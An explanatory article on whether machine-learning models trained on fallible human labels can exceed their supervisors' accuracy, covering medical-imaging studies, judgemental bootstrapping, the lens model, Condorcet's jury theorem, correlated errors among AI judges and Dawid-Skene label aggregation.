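# Whether a Model Can Exceed the Reliability of Its Fallible Human Supervisors

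## What it means for a model to exceed its supervisors

Machine-learning models learn many tasks from examples that people have labelled with answers. Ophthalmologists grade eye photographs, and a model learns from those grades to grade eye disease itself. Paid raters pick the better of two chatbot replies, and developers train the chatbot to write replies like the ones the raters picked. These people make mistakes, often more than an outsider would guess. The question is whether a model that learned from them can be right more often than they are.

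*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a Google study of eye-disease grading, argues that the quality of the labels does not set an upper bound on the trained network. This is surprising, because if a student has only the teacher's answers, and a fifth of those are wrong, it is hard to see where better ones would come from. The claim depends on the teacher's errors being random. With errors of another kind, label quality can set exactly such a bound.

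### How supervisors enter training

A *supervisor* is any person or model whose labels, examples or judgements developers use to train another model. The simplest thing a supervisor can supply is a *label*, the answer attached to one training example, such as "moderate" for an eye photograph or "no fluid" for a chest X-ray. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely fit the labels. People don't have to write labels specifically for training. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) labelled 224,316 chest X-rays by running a rule-based program over reports that radiologists at Stanford Hospital had already written in their ordinary work.

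A supervisor can also give a *demonstration*, a complete answer for the model to imitate, or a *comparison*, a choice between two outputs. Developers use many comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts what human judges will prefer, and then use its scores to train the model they want to improve. Labelers often disagree about comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied this method to summaries, labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who supplied its training data.

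Language models receive human supervision only after *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of it. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that this objective takes no account of what people think of the model's outputs. To make up for this, developers collect human feedback and use it in *fine-tuning*, the later and narrower stage. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, describes GPT-4 before fine-tuning as good at producing text like its training data but not ready to follow instructions. By the time a supervisor provides the first label, the model has already learned a good deal from text that other people wrote, so the supervisor is not its only source of knowledge.

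### Random and systematic error

The *ground truth* for an example is the correct answer, whether or not anyone involved in training knows it. *Accuracy* is how often a judge's answers match the ground truth. *Consistency* is how often a judge gives the same answer when shown the same case twice. Most people mean accuracy when they call a judge reliable, but psychologists use "reliability" to mean consistency.

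Suppose two doctors read scans for tumours, and each is wrong on 20% of them. The first makes random mistakes. On any scan, he has a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer because he loses concentration or ticks the wrong box. The second always gives the same answer to the same scan, but she once learned, wrongly, that a certain kind of tumour is a harmless shadow, and it appears on 20% of scans. If they read all the scans again, the first doctor will repeat his own answer on only 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 for being right twice, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for being wrong twice). The second will repeat hers on every scan, even though she is no more accurate than the first.

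The first doctor's mistakes are *random error*, meaning that nothing about the case predicts them. The second doctor's are *systematic error*, meaning that they recur on cases of a certain kind, so a model can learn them. Suppose we train one model on each doctor's labels. About four in five of the first doctor's labels are correct for every kind of scan, including those with shadows, so a model that learns his usual answer for each kind will be right where he slips. The second doctor labeled every one of those shadows "harmless", so the rule that best fits her labels includes her mistake, and more of her labels would only reinforce it. The upper bound therefore holds only for the model trained on her labels.

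Real experts are fallible enough for this to matter. Guan and colleagues used retinal photographs that ophthalmologists, some in their last year of training, had sorted into five grades of diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the eye. Two doctors agreed on the grade 55.4% of the time. A doctor who graded the same photograph again later gave the same grade only 70.7% of the time.

If each picture has one correct grade, then whenever two grades differ, at least one is wrong. So 44.6 disagreements in a hundred pairs mean at least 44.6 wrong grades in two hundred, an average error rate of at least 22.3%. The true rate could be much higher, since two doctors who agree may share a mistake. If the doctors all graded the same way and differed only through random slips, each would agree with a colleague about as often as with himself. They agree with colleagues about 15 percentage points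 less, so they also differ in consistent ways, unless memory of the picture or the choice of pictures explains the gap. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports similar, more recent numbers from another specialty, with two radiologists giving the same answer on 111 of 150 radiographs, or 74%.

Some of the errors are plainly systematic, like the second doctor's. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three ophthalmologists grade 1,813 retinal photographs for which three retina specialists had agreed on a grade after discussion. Each ophthalmologist missed about a quarter of the cases of moderate or worse disease, but raised a false alarm on at most 2.5% of the rest. Ticking the wrong box by accident would not produce such different error rates. A specialist then reviewed the 193 disagreements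 between the ophthalmologists' majority vote and the agreed grade. The most common cause, at 36%, was an overlooked microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% were over whether a mark was disease or an artifact of the photograph, such as a speck of dust. These mistakes occur on recognisable kinds of picture, so a model could learn them along with everything else.

### Four benchmarks

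A claim that a model "exceeds its supervisors" can compare the model with the average supervisor, the best supervisor, the supervisors' combined verdict, or the same model trained on ground truth. People often don't specify which comparison they mean, and a model can exceed one of these baselines but not another.

A model that beats the average supervisor is right more often than one picked at random. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a result about this benchmark that rescues part of the original intuition. Let k experts label examples from the same pool, each expert equally often, and let a model learn to reproduce the resulting mix of answers perfectly, giving each answer exactly as often as the experts as a group give it. If R is the expected score, then

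R(model) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k.

A model that perfectly mimics a group of experts, giving each answer as often as they do, scores exactly their average, so it cannot beat the best expert. To beat that expert, it has to stop mimicking in some respect, for instance by always giving the answer it rates most probable.

Zhang and colleagues define "transcendence" as outperforming the best supervisor, meaning that R(model) exceeds the highest expert score. They tested for it by training chess models on games by human players below a set rating. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, but the model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. The same method can therefore meet this standard with some supervisors and fail with others, even in the same game.

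The combined verdict is what the supervisors decide together, by majority vote or after discussion. It is usually harder to beat than the best individual, but not always. Suppose one doctor is right 95% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right about 82% of the time, so the first doctor alone is more reliable.

The remaining comparison is between the model and the same model fine-tuned on ground truth, whose score Burns and colleagues call the strong ceiling. The gap between the two scores measures how much performance is lost to the faulty labels. When a weak model supervises a strong one, the strong model may outperform every supervisor and still score well below its ceiling. A model can also reach its ceiling but remain worse than every supervisor, if the network is too small for the task or the training examples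 are too few.

In medical imaging, some models have passed one of these marks and failed the next. Krause and colleagues used a weighted kappa to compare their model's and doctors' grades with the specialists' agreed grades. This measure of agreement is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts large misgradings more heavily than small ones. The three ophthalmologists scored 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. The model scored 0.84, above their average and level with the best of them, but the ophthalmologists' majority vote scored 0.87. The best retina specialist scored 0.91, but had also helped to settle the agreed grades.

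Whether a model exceeds its supervisors also depends on the measure. The same model caught 97.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, against 83.8% for the ophthalmologists' majority vote. Judged on that measure alone, it beat every individual ophthalmologist and the vote. But it also raised false alarms on 7.7% of the remaining photographs, against 1.9% for the vote. Krause and colleagues had set it to be sensitive, as one would for screening.

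*CheXpert* distinguishes more clearly between outperforming individual experts and outperforming their majority vote. Irvin and colleagues tested their model on 500 chest X-ray studies, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct answer, and compared it with three other radiologists. The model did better than each of the three, but not better than their majority vote, at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. It did better than two of the three on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and worse than all three on atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung).

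These three radiologists stood in for the model's actual supervisors, the other doctors whose reports supplied the training labels. But Irvin and colleagues also scored labels of the kind the model had learned from, extracted from the reports on the test patients. The model matched or beat those labels on every finding except atelectasis, even when the scoring counted every uncertain label as correct. This is a very direct case of a model exceeding its own supervision, although some of the labels' errors may be the extraction program's and not the radiologists'. Irvin and colleagues ran no significance test on the comparison with the three radiologists.

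The ground-truth benchmark is the hardest to apply because it requires correct labels for a whole training set. Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, came close to having them. They trained four network designs on MRI scans of 75 men, once with radiologists' outlines of the tumours and once with a pathologist's outlines, drawn on images of the surgically removed prostates. The radiologists' labels were clearly worse. All 40 men in the surgical test group had cancer, but the radiologists had outlined nothing in nine of them.

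Yet the effect on the networks was mixed. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured how well each network separated cancerous regions from healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Switching to the pathologist's labels raised the scores of two designs (from 0.87 to 0.90 and from 0.77 to 0.82) and lowered those of two others (from 0.90 to 0.85 and from 0.88 to 0.86). Scores varied widely between patients, and with 40 patients, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude, partly from further labels produced by a pathology algorithm, that training on radiologists' labels produces weaker networks. That may well be true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

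Outside medicine, the phrase "human performance" often leaves the choice of benchmark unclear. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tests. The best systems had outscored people on six of them. The human score was an average over four annotators for one test and a majority vote for most of the others. In SQuAD1.1, a reading-comprehension test, it was one arbitrary annotator's answers checked against the rest. A system can be "superhuman" by one of these definitions and not by another, so they ask test makers to publish each annotator's answers so that anyone can calculate the best and worst annotators' scores.

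Some newer tests specify a demanding expert baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems design experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline. This can be harder to beat than the best single expert, because different experts may produce the best attempt on different tasks.

A model can pass one or more of these marks in several ways. A model of a single judge can reproduce that person's judgement without the inconsistency. In a model of many judges, the judges' independent errors can cancel out. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that such a model can follow each expert mainly on the subjects that expert knows, or combine facts that no one expert knows all of. A network trained on randomly corrupted labels can still learn the most common answer, and a strong model trained by a weak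 supervisor can draw on what it knew before that training.

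## Why a model of one judge can beat the judge

In the 1960s psychologists found that a simple weighted sum, fitted to one expert's past judgements, often judged new cases better than the expert. They call the method *judgemental bootstrapping*. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, credits the name to the psychologist Robyn Dawes and explains it by the idea that forecasters can lift themselves by their own bootstraps. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.)

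### Fitting an equation to a judge

Suppose an admissions tutor rates 200 applicants from 0 to 100 for how well she expects them to do at university. Each file holds three numbers, or *cues*: a test score, a grade average and a teacher's rating. An analyst takes her 200 ratings and runs a regression, which finds the weights that bring this sum as close as possible to them:

rating ≈ a + b₁ × test score + b₂ × grade average + b₃ × teacher's rating

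Nobody tells the analyst how the applicants actually did. For each new applicant, the analyst puts the three cues into the equation and uses the result instead of the tutor's rating.

This can help because the tutor is inconsistent. She marks one file down because she is tired and another up because the one before it was dreadful. These errors are random, so they mostly cancel out when the regression estimates the weights from 200 files. The equation keeps her usual way of weighing grades against test scores and applies it identically to every file.

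But if the tutor reads the applicants' letters, or distrusts a high test score when the grades are poor, a weighted sum of three cues leaves that out. The equation beats her only if the random error it removes is larger than the valid judgement it drops.

### When the equation wins

Psychologists can compare the two exactly. They measure accuracy here as a correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth, which they call *validity*: 1 means that the ratings rise and fall in perfect step with the truth, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to it. The *lens model equation* splits the judge's validity into parts:

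r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

It involves two regressions on the same cues, one fitted to the judge's ratings and one fitted to the truth. The symbols are all correlations:

- r_a is the judge's validity.
- R_e is the correlation between the truth and the equation fitted to the truth. It measures how far a weighted sum of these cues can predict the outcome at all.
- R_s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the equation fitted to them.
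- G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It is high if the judge weights the cues much as the truth does.
- C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge picks up something true that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

The formula follows from using regression on the cues to split both the ratings and the truth into a fitted part and a remainder. Each remainder is uncorrelated with the cues, so the ratings can correlate with the truth only through their fitted parts (the first term) or their remainders (the second).

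Now replace the judge with her equation. The equation's scores are all fitted part and no remainder, so R_s becomes 1 and the second term disappears. The equation's own validity is therefore G·R_e. Subtracting the judge's validity from this gives

G·R_e − r_a = G·R_e·(1−R_s) − C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

and the equation beats the judge whenever the first term on the right is larger than the second.

Suppose the tutor has G = 0.8, R_e = 0.7, R_s = 0.8 and C = 0.1. Her equation's validity is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Her own validity is lower, at (0.56 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.714 × 0.6) = 0.448 + 0.043 ≈ 0.49.

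Suppose instead that she learns a good deal from the letters, so that C is 0.4 and everything else stays the same. The equation's validity is still 0.56, but hers rises to 0.448 + 0.171, or 0.62, so replacing her with the equation would be a mistake. With these numbers, the two are equally valid when C is about 0.26.

R_s measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings, though many authors call it her consistency. A judge who followed a complicated rule perfectly consistently would also have an R_s below 1. The part of a judge's ratings that the weighted sum misses can be a mix of random error, valid insight and fixed quirks, and only C measures how much of it tracks the truth.

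### Goldberg's psychologists

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) tested the method on the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and each profile consisted of 11 scores. Many clinicians thought the method unsuitable for this task because they believed that the pattern among the scores mattered, so adding them up would work badly. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, and Goldberg fitted one equation to each psychologist's ratings.

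The psychologists' average validity was 0.28, and their equations' was 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 equations (86%) beat the psychologist they came from, and the other four trailed by no more than about 0.01. The algebra above is exact only for the cases used in fitting, but the result also held on new cases. When Goldberg fitted the equations to half the profiles and tested them on the other half, 86% still beat their psychologists. When he used only a tenth of the profiles for fitting, 72% did.

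So the equations often beat the clinicians, but only by a little. The formula shows why. With Goldberg's averages (G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77, C = 0.08), it implies that removing the scatter in the ratings raised accuracy by about 0.07, while losing what the equations could not express lowered it by 0.04 to 0.05. The clinicians were apparently right that the profiles contained useful information that a weighted sum missed, but they didn't use it well enough to make up for their inconsistency.

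In one group of 181 patients, the psychologists did better than their equations, averaging 0.20 against 0.13. G was only 0.24, so their weights bore little relation to the right ones, while C was 0.19. The equations did not capture about half of what the psychologists got right about these patients.

The typical equation beat the psychologist it modelled, but it did worse than the best psychologist (0.39) and the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings (0.35). Fitting an equation to that average brought no improvement (0.33), since averaging across judges had already removed much of the scatter. An equation fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46, though testing it on the same patients used to fit it slightly inflates the figure. Modelling a typical psychologist therefore closed about a sixth of the gap between that psychologist and an equation trained on the true diagnoses.

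### How large the gain usually is

In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) concluded that the method improves judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". Two later meta-analyses broadly support this conclusion.

The working paper version of *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected 259 tasks from 78 papers. Judges had an average validity of 0.55, and the equations fitted to them averaged 0.64. The equations' advantage was larger when the cues predicted the truth well, when a weighted sum fitted the judge badly, and when C was small. It was also larger when experimenters supplied the cues, when the cues overlapped little, and when judges had little experience. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

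The model's average gain over the judge fell with experience, from 0.11 for novices to 0.05 for people with some training and 0.01 for experts. Experts also had a higher C than novices (0.17 against 0.03), so an equation fitted to an expert misses more valid judgement. Most of the 259 tasks came from laboratories, where experimenters often constructed the correct answers from the cues alone, leaving judges no other useful information to notice. The average gain was 0.10 in the laboratory and 0.06 in field studies.

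*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies in which judges could learn from feedback, because people rarely get it in real decisions. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 equations. The equations scored higher than the judges in 42 of the 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The largest gains, 0.73 and 0.67, came from one small study in which eight students predicted other students' scores on an attitude scale. The worst results came from a study in which judges estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests. The equations scored 0.14 to 0.19 lower than the judges there, although they scored 0.05 higher in another study of the same task.

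Kaufmann and Wittmann also found a smaller gain over experts (0.03) than over novices (0.12). But when they corrected for measurement error on a subset of 44 tasks, the overall gain rose to 0.23, and the gain was larger over experts (0.22) than over novices (0.17). They warn that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, so it's unclear from these results whether experts or novices benefit more.

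Whether a model beats the judge also depends on how the analyst scales the cues. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes the one published case he knew of in which models of judges failed to beat the judges. Forty-three bank loan officers used financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the equations modelling them 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own equation. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios were badly skewed, with a few extreme values. When he rescaled the ratios and refitted the equations to the same judgements, 72% of the equations beat their officers.

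### The objection from random weights

The usual explanation for why the model can beat the judge is that the equation keeps the judge's skill and leaves out the noise. Dawes pointed out that nobody had tested whether it keeps the skill. Any equation is perfectly consistent, so showing that the judge's weights contain skill requires comparing them with weights from another source.

Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, had made that comparison in 1974 on five sets of data. They put all the cues on a common scale and gave each one the sign that made it point the right way, so that better grades, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. Then they drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times per data set. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. These are the average validities:

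| Task | Judges | Equations fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
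| Artificial values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights in the first two tasks and clearly better in the next two. The judges' weights clearly beat random ones only in the ellipse task, where the judges learned the right answer after every trial. Equal weights did better than both in every task.

This happens because changing the weights in a sum usually has little effect on its predictions. If two cues are unrelated, a sum that counts the first double and a sum that counts the second double still correlate at 0.80. As long as the signs are right, only very odd weights make the predictions much worse. On this evidence, most of the gain came from using a fixed weighted sum, and the judges' sense of how much each cue matters added little or even did harm.

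That seriously undermines the idea of distilled skill, but the equation still beats the judge. It also doesn't rule out the judge's skill in choosing the cues and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, which the comparison took for granted. Dawes argues that this is where expertise lies. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors' overall ratings of severity had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features the same doctors had recorded from the biopsies did predict survival.

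Random weights can also test the role of consistency by itself. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) used them on three sets of hiring data covering 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Supervisors' later ratings of job performance served as an imperfect measure of the truth. The psychologists' overall ratings had validities of 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13. Sets of random positive weights, each applied unchanged to every candidate, had average validities of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24. They beat the psychologists in 77% of 10,000 draws in the first data set and in every draw in the other two.

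Yu and Kuncel then drew new random weights for every candidate. The average validities fell to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12, about half their previous values. Nothing else had changed, so inconsistency alone caused the drop. The psychologists beat these shifting weights in most draws (100%, 92% and 78%), so they did have some valid policy. But each data set pooled the ratings of between 23 and 30 psychologists, because few had assessed enough candidates to study individually, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be disagreement between psychologists.

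In practice, the objection is strongest when someone can set the signs by hand. An analyst who already knows that good grades count in a student's favor hardly needs the tutor's ratings. A model trained only on ratings must learn the signs from them too, and will get them wrong wherever the judge does.

### What the equation keeps

Fitting an equation to a judge does not change G. If she consistently gives a useless cue a heavy weight, the regression will reproduce that weight in the equation. The doctor who always took one kind of tumour for a harmless shadow made this kind of consistent error, and a neural network can learn such errors too.

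An early example is Hughes's 1917 study of American corn judges. According to Armstrong, Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. An equation fitted to a typical expert matched the experts' ratings closely but had only a small correlation with the actual yield, because it copied their mistake of giving too much weight to the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts themselves were, so nobody knows whether the equation beat them.

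In another study that Armstrong describes, fifteen psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. They treated suspiciousness as a warning sign (it correlated 0.49 with their predictions), though it had no relation to actual assaults (−0.03). An equation fitted to their predictions would very likely mark suspicious patients as dangerous every time. Asking more psychiatrists wouldn't necessarily help. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that if judges share a misconception about the value of a piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it.

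Removing the judge's inconsistency can even make matters worse. When C is zero, the equation's validity is the judge's validity divided by R_s, which magnifies it whether it is positive or negative. A judge with a validity of −0.20 and an R_s of 0.8 yields an equation with a validity of −0.25. Armstrong's example is academic reviewers, whom experiments have shown to be biased against surprising findings. He suggests that researchers with such findings should hope reviewing stays unreliable, since an inconsistent reviewer may eventually accept one.

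## Combining the labels of many judges

The average of all the ratings by Goldberg's psychologists had a higher validity than the ratings of a typical psychologist or a typical equation. Developers rely on the same effect when they collect several labels for each training example and combine them. The combined labels can be right more often than any one judge's labels, which gives the model better supervision than any one judge could. The size of the improvement depends mostly on how independent the judges' mistakes are.

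### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the simplest case in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, every judge is right with the same probability p, and the judges' errors are independent. If p is above one half, a majority vote of three or more judges is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more judges join.

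If three judges are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. For eleven such judges, the same calculation gives about 92%.

Adding judges makes a majority vote more reliable when each judge's probability of being right, p, is above one half. When two judges join a panel with an odd number of members, they can change the verdict only if it was decided by one vote. In that case, they correct a wrong verdict if both are right and spoil a right one if both are wrong. Correcting is p/(1−p) times as likely as spoiling, or 2.3 times when p is 0.7. When p is below one half, spoiling is more likely, so each added pair makes the majority less reliable. If each judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority of a three-judge panel is right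 21.6% of the time, and that of an eleven-judge panel about 8%.

The theorem applies to each case separately, and judges who are usually right can still be wrong more often than not on some kinds of case. Suppose doctors are right 90% of the time on three quarters of all scans and 10% of the time on the rest, where tumours look like harmless shadows. Each doctor is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of eleven doctors gets nearly all the ordinary scans right and nearly all the shadowy ones wrong, so it is right about 75% of the time. It would be right 92% of the time if the doctors erred independently and were 70% accurate on every scan. Adding more doctors would not raise the majority's accuracy above 75%.

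With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as the wrong votes are spread across the other answers. If 40% of doctors would give a photograph the correct grade and 15% would choose each of the four other grades, a large enough panel will almost always give the correct grade the most votes.

### The limit set by correlation

When judges give numbers instead of votes, a short formula shows how much averaging can achieve. Let each judge's error have variance σ², and let any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

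σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

Averaging the labels of more judges reduces only the part of the error variance that the judges don't share. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ = 0.2, averaging five judges leaves 36% of one judge's error variance, ten leave 28%, and a hundred leave 20.8%. No number of judges can bring it below 20%. Variance also excludes any error that is the same on every case. If all the judges rate everything ten points too high, their average is ten points too high as well.

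The same formula gives an *effective number* of judges, n / (1 + (n−1)ρ), which is how many independent judges would produce an equally precise average. With ρ = 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise the effective number above five. Researchers often apply the formula to votes by scoring each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one and correlating the scores. The result is only a rough guide, because a majority's accuracy doesn't depend on pairwise correlations alone.

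### How far real judges share their errors

People tend to make mistakes on the same cases. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reanalysed an experiment in which ten people named the objects in 1,280 images, each shown for a fifth of a second. The images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people tended to get the same images right or wrong, with an average kappa of 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The images were unusual, so this figure may not apply to ordinary labelling.

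Voting looks better in Krause and colleagues' study of eye doctors. The three ophthalmologists each missed about a quarter of the cases of moderate or worse disease, but their majority vote caught about 84% of them, as expected if their errors were independent. The three retina specialists caught between 74.4% and 82.1% individually and 88.1% by majority, which is also close to the result expected from independent errors. They found the other 11.9% only by discussing the photographs they had disagreed on. But they did not discuss photographs on which all three had agreed, so any case that all three missed in the same way counted as correctly graded. The true overlap in their errors could therefore be larger.

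Panels of AI judges do much worse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 sentence pairs to nine language models from seven developers, all from 2024 or 2025. The models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

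The panel was right 72.0% of the time, which is better than the average model (about 68%) but about the same as the best one (71.8%). Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. However, finding the best judge requires an answer key, which a vote does not need. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

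For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten human labels on these datasets are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of only about 0.08 to 0.16. That estimate somewhat overstates the independence of the human labels, because the human majority defined the correct answers and a mistake that most people make therefore doesn't count as a mistake.

Other tasks show similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

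Choosing judges from different developers makes their errors only somewhat more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Panels of more accurate judges may therefore make less independent errors.

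Still, a panel can be useful even when its judges' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check labels for online shopping data, some of them from the same model family with different prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge. Correlations were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, a bigger difference than Kohli found (0.44 and 0.39).

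Asking one model many times helps least. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 fairly small models on 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, averaging up to 30 answers per question from each model. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. For any given question, the answers scattered independently around the model's average answer, much as Condorcet's theorem requires. But that average was wrong, and this shared error made up about 91% of the error variance. Averaging more answers from the same model can't remove it.

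### Weighing judges without an answer key

A majority vote counts the best and worst judges equally. Someone who knew how accurate each judge was could weight the votes, but measuring accuracy seems to require the answers the judges are supposed to supply. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for medical records with an algorithm that estimates the answers and the judges' error rates together, using each to improve the other.

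Suppose five doctors label eight scans as showing a tumour (T) or healthy tissue (H):

| Scan | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | T | H | T |
| 2 | T | T | T | H | T | T |
| 3 | T | T | H | T | T | T |
| 4 | T | T | H | H | H | H |
| 5 | H | H | T | H | H | H |
| 6 | H | H | H | T | H | H |
| 7 | H | H | H | H | T | H |
| 8 | H | H | T | T | H | H |

The algorithm starts by estimating the true labels, usually by majority vote. Here the vote labels scans 1 to 3 as tumours and scans 4 to 8 as healthy.

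Next it treats those guesses as correct and estimates a *confusion table* for each doctor, which records how often the doctor gives each label to cases of each true kind:

| Doctor | Says T when the guess is T | Says T when the guess is H |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 | 1/5 |
| B | 3/3 | 1/5 |
| C | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| D | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| E | 2/3 | 1/5 |

Then it uses these tables to reweigh the votes. For each scan and each possible truth, it multiplies how common that truth is by the chance that each doctor would have given the label they gave. On scan 4, doctors A and B said T and the others said H, so the two products are

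- tumour: 3/8 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.0139
- healthy: 5/8 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 3/5 × 3/5 × 4/5 = 0.0072

The probability of a tumour is 0.0139 / (0.0139 + 0.0072), or 66%. The answers of doctors A and B outweigh those of C, D and E because A and B agree with the majority on every other scan, while C, D and E repeatedly disagree with it. The other seven scans keep their majority answers.

Finally the algorithm repeats the last two steps with the new probabilities in place of the first guesses, so that scan 4 now counts as 0.66 of a tumour. A and B's apparent rate of false alarms halves to about 10%, and C, D and E look worse at spotting tumours. The probability that scan 4 shows a tumour rises to 97%. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing. (Eight scans are far too few to trust in practice.)

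There are simpler and more cautious versions. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) describes one that gives each judge a single accuracy instead of a whole table, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two language models. Because two judges who disagree provide no majority to start from, it used 400 human-labelled examples to start the process.

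Multiplying the doctors' chances together is valid only if their errors are independent once the truth is known. In symbols, for two judges A and B,

P(A's label, B's label | truth) = P(A's label | truth) × P(B's label | truth)

Now suppose that C, D and E trained under the same senior doctor and always give the same label, right or wrong. They form the majority on every scan, so the algorithm's first guesses are their answers. Their confusion tables then show no errors, and the reweighing assigns their answers a probability of 100%. The algorithm stops there, treating every mistake the three make as correct and counting A and B as wrong whenever they correctly disagree. More scans would not help. *Max-MIG* (2019) gives a similar example of junior experts advised by the same senior, and warns that methods that assume independent mistakes give biased results in such cases.

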